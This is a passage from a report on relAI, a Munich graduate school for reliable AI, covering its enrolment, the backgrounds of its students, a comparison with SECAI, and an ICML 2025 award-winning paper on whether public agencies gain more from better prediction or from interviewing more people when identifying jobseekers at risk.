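| October 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 50 at one event |
| Mid-2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | More than 100 |

The October figure is attendance at an event, not enrolment, but it is plausible as total enrolment. A full yearly intake of 15 master's students and 10 doctoral candidates that autumn would have brought the school from 28 students to 53.

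If relAI fills every place, it will have about 30 master's students over two years and 30 funded PhD candidates over three. These figures are calculated capacities, and the actual number of students may be lower because some scholarships last less than two years.

The 2026 total exceeds this capacity of 60 by at least 40. Associated PhD candidates probably account for most of the difference, because the DAAD lets a school include as many externally funded people as it funds itself. relAI may also have funded more students than it planned to in 2023.

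There are no public totals for 2024 or 2025. relAI planned to take on more PhD candidates from April 2026 but has not announced how many it appointed. The DAAD refers to an online overview of the students relAI currently funds, which is the best source for an up-to-date split, though it may omit associated candidates.

### The size of the first cohort

In the DAAD's multimedia portrait of the schools, *Welcome to the Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence*, Ayday remembers the first cohort as "twelve young AI enthusiasts from all over the world". Kutyniok counted only eight master's students in July 2023, about ten months after that cohort started.

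Both numbers could be right. Ayday joined as a master's student but does not say whether the other eleven did, and LMU expected master's and PhD students to start together in autumn 2022. The twelve could have been eight master's students and four doctoral candidates. Alternatively, twelve master's students may have started and some may have finished or left by the following summer.

The 20 doctoral candidates are harder to explain, because relAI offers only 10 funded positions a year. They may have come from two intakes, the first in autumn 2022 and the second through a call EuroTech Universities announced that December. The 20 could also include associated candidates. Without a published breakdown, the figure does not show that relAI ever funded 20 doctorates at once.

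### Nationality, gender and subject

None of these counts is broken down by nationality, gender, subject or university, so it is unclear whether relAI meets the DAAD's target that at least half of the people it funds come from abroad.

Even a published percentage of foreign students would not distinguish between those relAI attracted to Germany and those it helped to keep there. The government wanted the Zuse Schools to do both. Ayday had moved to Germany at 17 for a bachelor's degree, according to the DAAD, so relAI did not attract her there, though it may have helped to keep her. Lüber writes that she came from Turkey as a relAI master's student, which could give the impression that the school brought her to Germany.

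Ayday told the DAAD that women were still a minority in AI research and that this was one of her reasons for applying. The Munich Data Science Institute's *Shaping the Future with Data* says that relAI aims to promote diversity, but does not give the proportion of women.

Individual profiles show that students come from several subjects:

- Ayday studied electrical engineering before a master's in robotics, cognition and intelligence.
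- Ziqing Zhao was already a graduate in electrical engineering at master's level before starting a second master's, in mathematics, at TUM (Zhao, in *Ziqing Zhao*).
- Annika Schneider, a PhD student at TUM and Helmholtz Munich, studied mathematics and then worked on wind power forecasting (Schneider, in *Annika Schneider*).
- Unai Fischer-Abaigar has two degrees in physics and is doing a doctorate in statistics at LMU, according to AIhub's *The value of prediction in identifying the worst-off* (2025).

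Applicants without a computer science degree are therefore not unusual at relAI. Three of these four students are at TUM, but students with public profiles are not a representative sample, so this doesn't show how relAI's students are split between the universities.

### A comparison with SECAI

SECAI, the Zuse School in Dresden and Leipzig, has published more about its size. It had 31 doctoral students and clinician scientists (doctors who also do research) in 2024, according to TU Dresden's *SECAI celebrates its 3rd anniversary* (2025). Two people had completed their training at its graduate school, and people connected with SECAI had founded three start-ups since 2022. TU Dresden also reports more than 80 scholarships but doesn't make clear whether they were awarded in 2024 alone or since the school began.

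In one round, apparently in autumn 2024, SECAI chose 28 scholarship holders from nearly 130 applicants, slightly more than one in five. That is almost twice the 15 master's places relAI planned for each year. SECAI's doctoral group is close in size to relAI's calculated capacity of 30 funded PhD candidates.

The comparison is rough. The two schools may award scholarships for different periods, so SECAI may not support twice as many master's students at once. SECAI's acceptance rate is also a poor guide to an applicant's chances at relAI, since Munich may attract more applicants or different ones.

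### From the master's to a doctorate or a job

Ayday is the best-documented example of a student who moved from relAI's first master's cohort to a relAI doctorate. During her master's, she worked as a research assistant at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin on methods for explaining how AI models reach their results.

Her conference poster featured Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof but was watching people's unconscious reactions to know when to stop. Like the pneumonia program that recognises a hospital's scanner, Hans got the right answer for the wrong reason.

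Ayday presented the poster at a meeting of the Zuse Schools in Dresden and at relAI's opening ceremony. One visitor who questioned her closely about it turned out to be doing similar research for Google. Ayday nevertheless decided to stay in academia and is now a student representative at relAI.

Mohamed Amine Ketata, another member of the first cohort, told the Munich Data Science Institute that they also hoped to stay at relAI for a doctorate.

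Other students gain research experience outside Munich during their master's. Jed Guzelkabaagac, a relAI scholar at TUM, did a research internship at the University of Alberta and joined a group in Tübingen for a master's thesis, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's page *Jed Guzelkabaagac*. Guzelkabaagac also co-wrote a paper on forecasting under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected it as a "spotlight" in 2025, an honour for the top 2.6 per cent of submissions. It is unclear whether relAI arranged or paid for any of this.

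There are no public figures on where relAI's graduates go, though enough time has passed for the school to collect some. A two-year scholarship that began in autumn 2022 ended in 2024, and a three-year doctoral contract that began at the same time ended in 2025.

The DAAD's multimedia portrait counts internships, start-ups and publications, but its totals cover all three Zuse Schools and do not show what relAI's students alone have produced. The counters can also display zero when they fail to load.

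### Prizes

The same DAAD portrait lists two awards for relAI's fellows and students: an ICML Outstanding Paper Award and a Young Researcher Award from IJAR, the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*. It also lists three best paper awards and a runner-up award that students won at leading conferences such as ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. The DAAD does not name the winners or say whether the best paper awards came from the main conferences or from the smaller, usually less competitive workshops held alongside them.

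The ICML award is almost certainly the one that Fischer-Abaigar won in July 2025 with Christoph Kern of LMU and Juan Carlos Perdomo, then at Harvard. It was one of six given that year, according to LMU Munich's *Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2025* (2025). relAI supports Fischer-Abaigar, and the winning paper acknowledges funding from the Zuse Schools programme. Fischer-Abaigar was a visiting fellow at Harvard in 2024, which is probably the research stay that Perdomo described to the DAAD.

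### What the ICML paper found

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo studied a choice that many public agencies face. An employment office, for example, wants to find the jobseekers most likely to stay unemployed for a long time, but it can interview only some of them. It could spend extra money on better predictions of who is at risk, or on more caseworkers to interview more people.

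They measured success by the share of people at risk whom the office reaches, and compared the two options using the prediction-access ratio:

**Prediction-access ratio = gain from a small increase in capacity ÷ gain from a small improvement in prediction**

Capacity here is the percentage of jobseekers the office can interview. Prediction quality is the percentage of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. If the ratio is 2, interviewing an extra 1 per cent of jobseekers achieves twice as much as explaining an extra 1 per cent of the variation. Hiring caseworkers to do those interviews is then the better investment, provided it costs less than twice as much as improving the model by that amount.

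In a simplified mathematical model, better prediction helped most when the existing predictions were almost useless or almost perfect. In between, extra interviewing capacity usually helped more than better prediction. This was true, for example, when predictions explained between 15 and 85 per cent of the variation, the group at risk made up between 3 and 50 per cent of the population, and the office could interview no more people than there were in that group.

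The researchers then tested these ideas on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers. Their prediction model explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for such predictions. About 15 per cent of the periods of unemployment lasted more than a year, which Germany defines as long-term unemployment.

Applied to 1,000 new jobseekers, of whom 150 will become long-term unemployed, their results work out roughly as follows:

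| People interviewed | How the office chooses them | Long-term unemployed people reached |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | At random | 15 |
| 100 | Highest predicted risk | 42 |
| 250 | Highest predicted risk | 84 |
| 400 | Highest predicted risk | 113 |

Even a weak model is much better than choosing at random, but with one the office still has to interview 400 people to reach three-quarters of the 150 at risk.

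A much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, reduced the share of people reached by only 1 to 8 per cent. An office might therefore do better to use the tree, which caseworkers can understand, and spend the savings on more interviews.

These results depend on two assumptions. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues treated an unnecessary interview as harmless, but it may not be if it puts unwanted pressure on a jobseeker or takes up their time. They also measured how many people the office finds, not how many of them it helps into work. Fischer-Abaigar told AIhub that future research should examine what makes an allocation of help good, and how algorithms can support caseworkers' judgement without restricting it.

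### How much of the success is due to relAI

Several institutions can claim some credit for the paper. Fischer-Abaigar and Kern listed LMU and the Munich Center for Machine Learning as their affiliations, and MCML (2025) celebrated the award as a success for its own researchers. The acknowledgements also name the Volkswagen Foundation and, for Perdomo's work, a Harvard research centre and the Sloan Foundation. If relAI paid for the stay at Harvard, it may have made the collaboration possible, but there is no public record of who paid.

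Prizes are a poor measure of what the school adds. relAI selects students with excellent degrees, and they work in research groups that already publish at the leading conferences, so a student who wins a prize might have won it without the school.

A better test would compare students whom relAI only just accepted with applicants it only just rejected. It could record how many in each group finished their degrees, how long they took and what jobs they found. With about 25 places a year, relAI would need data from several cohorts to get meaningful results.

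An outside evaluation could also help. In July 2025, the agency IMAP and external experts visited SECAI to assess how effective and sustainable the programme was, according to TU Dresden, but there is no public report of a similar visit to relAI. Applicants can do a small check themselves by asking a prospective supervisor what the group's former relAI students do now and what relAI paid for that the group could not have afforded.
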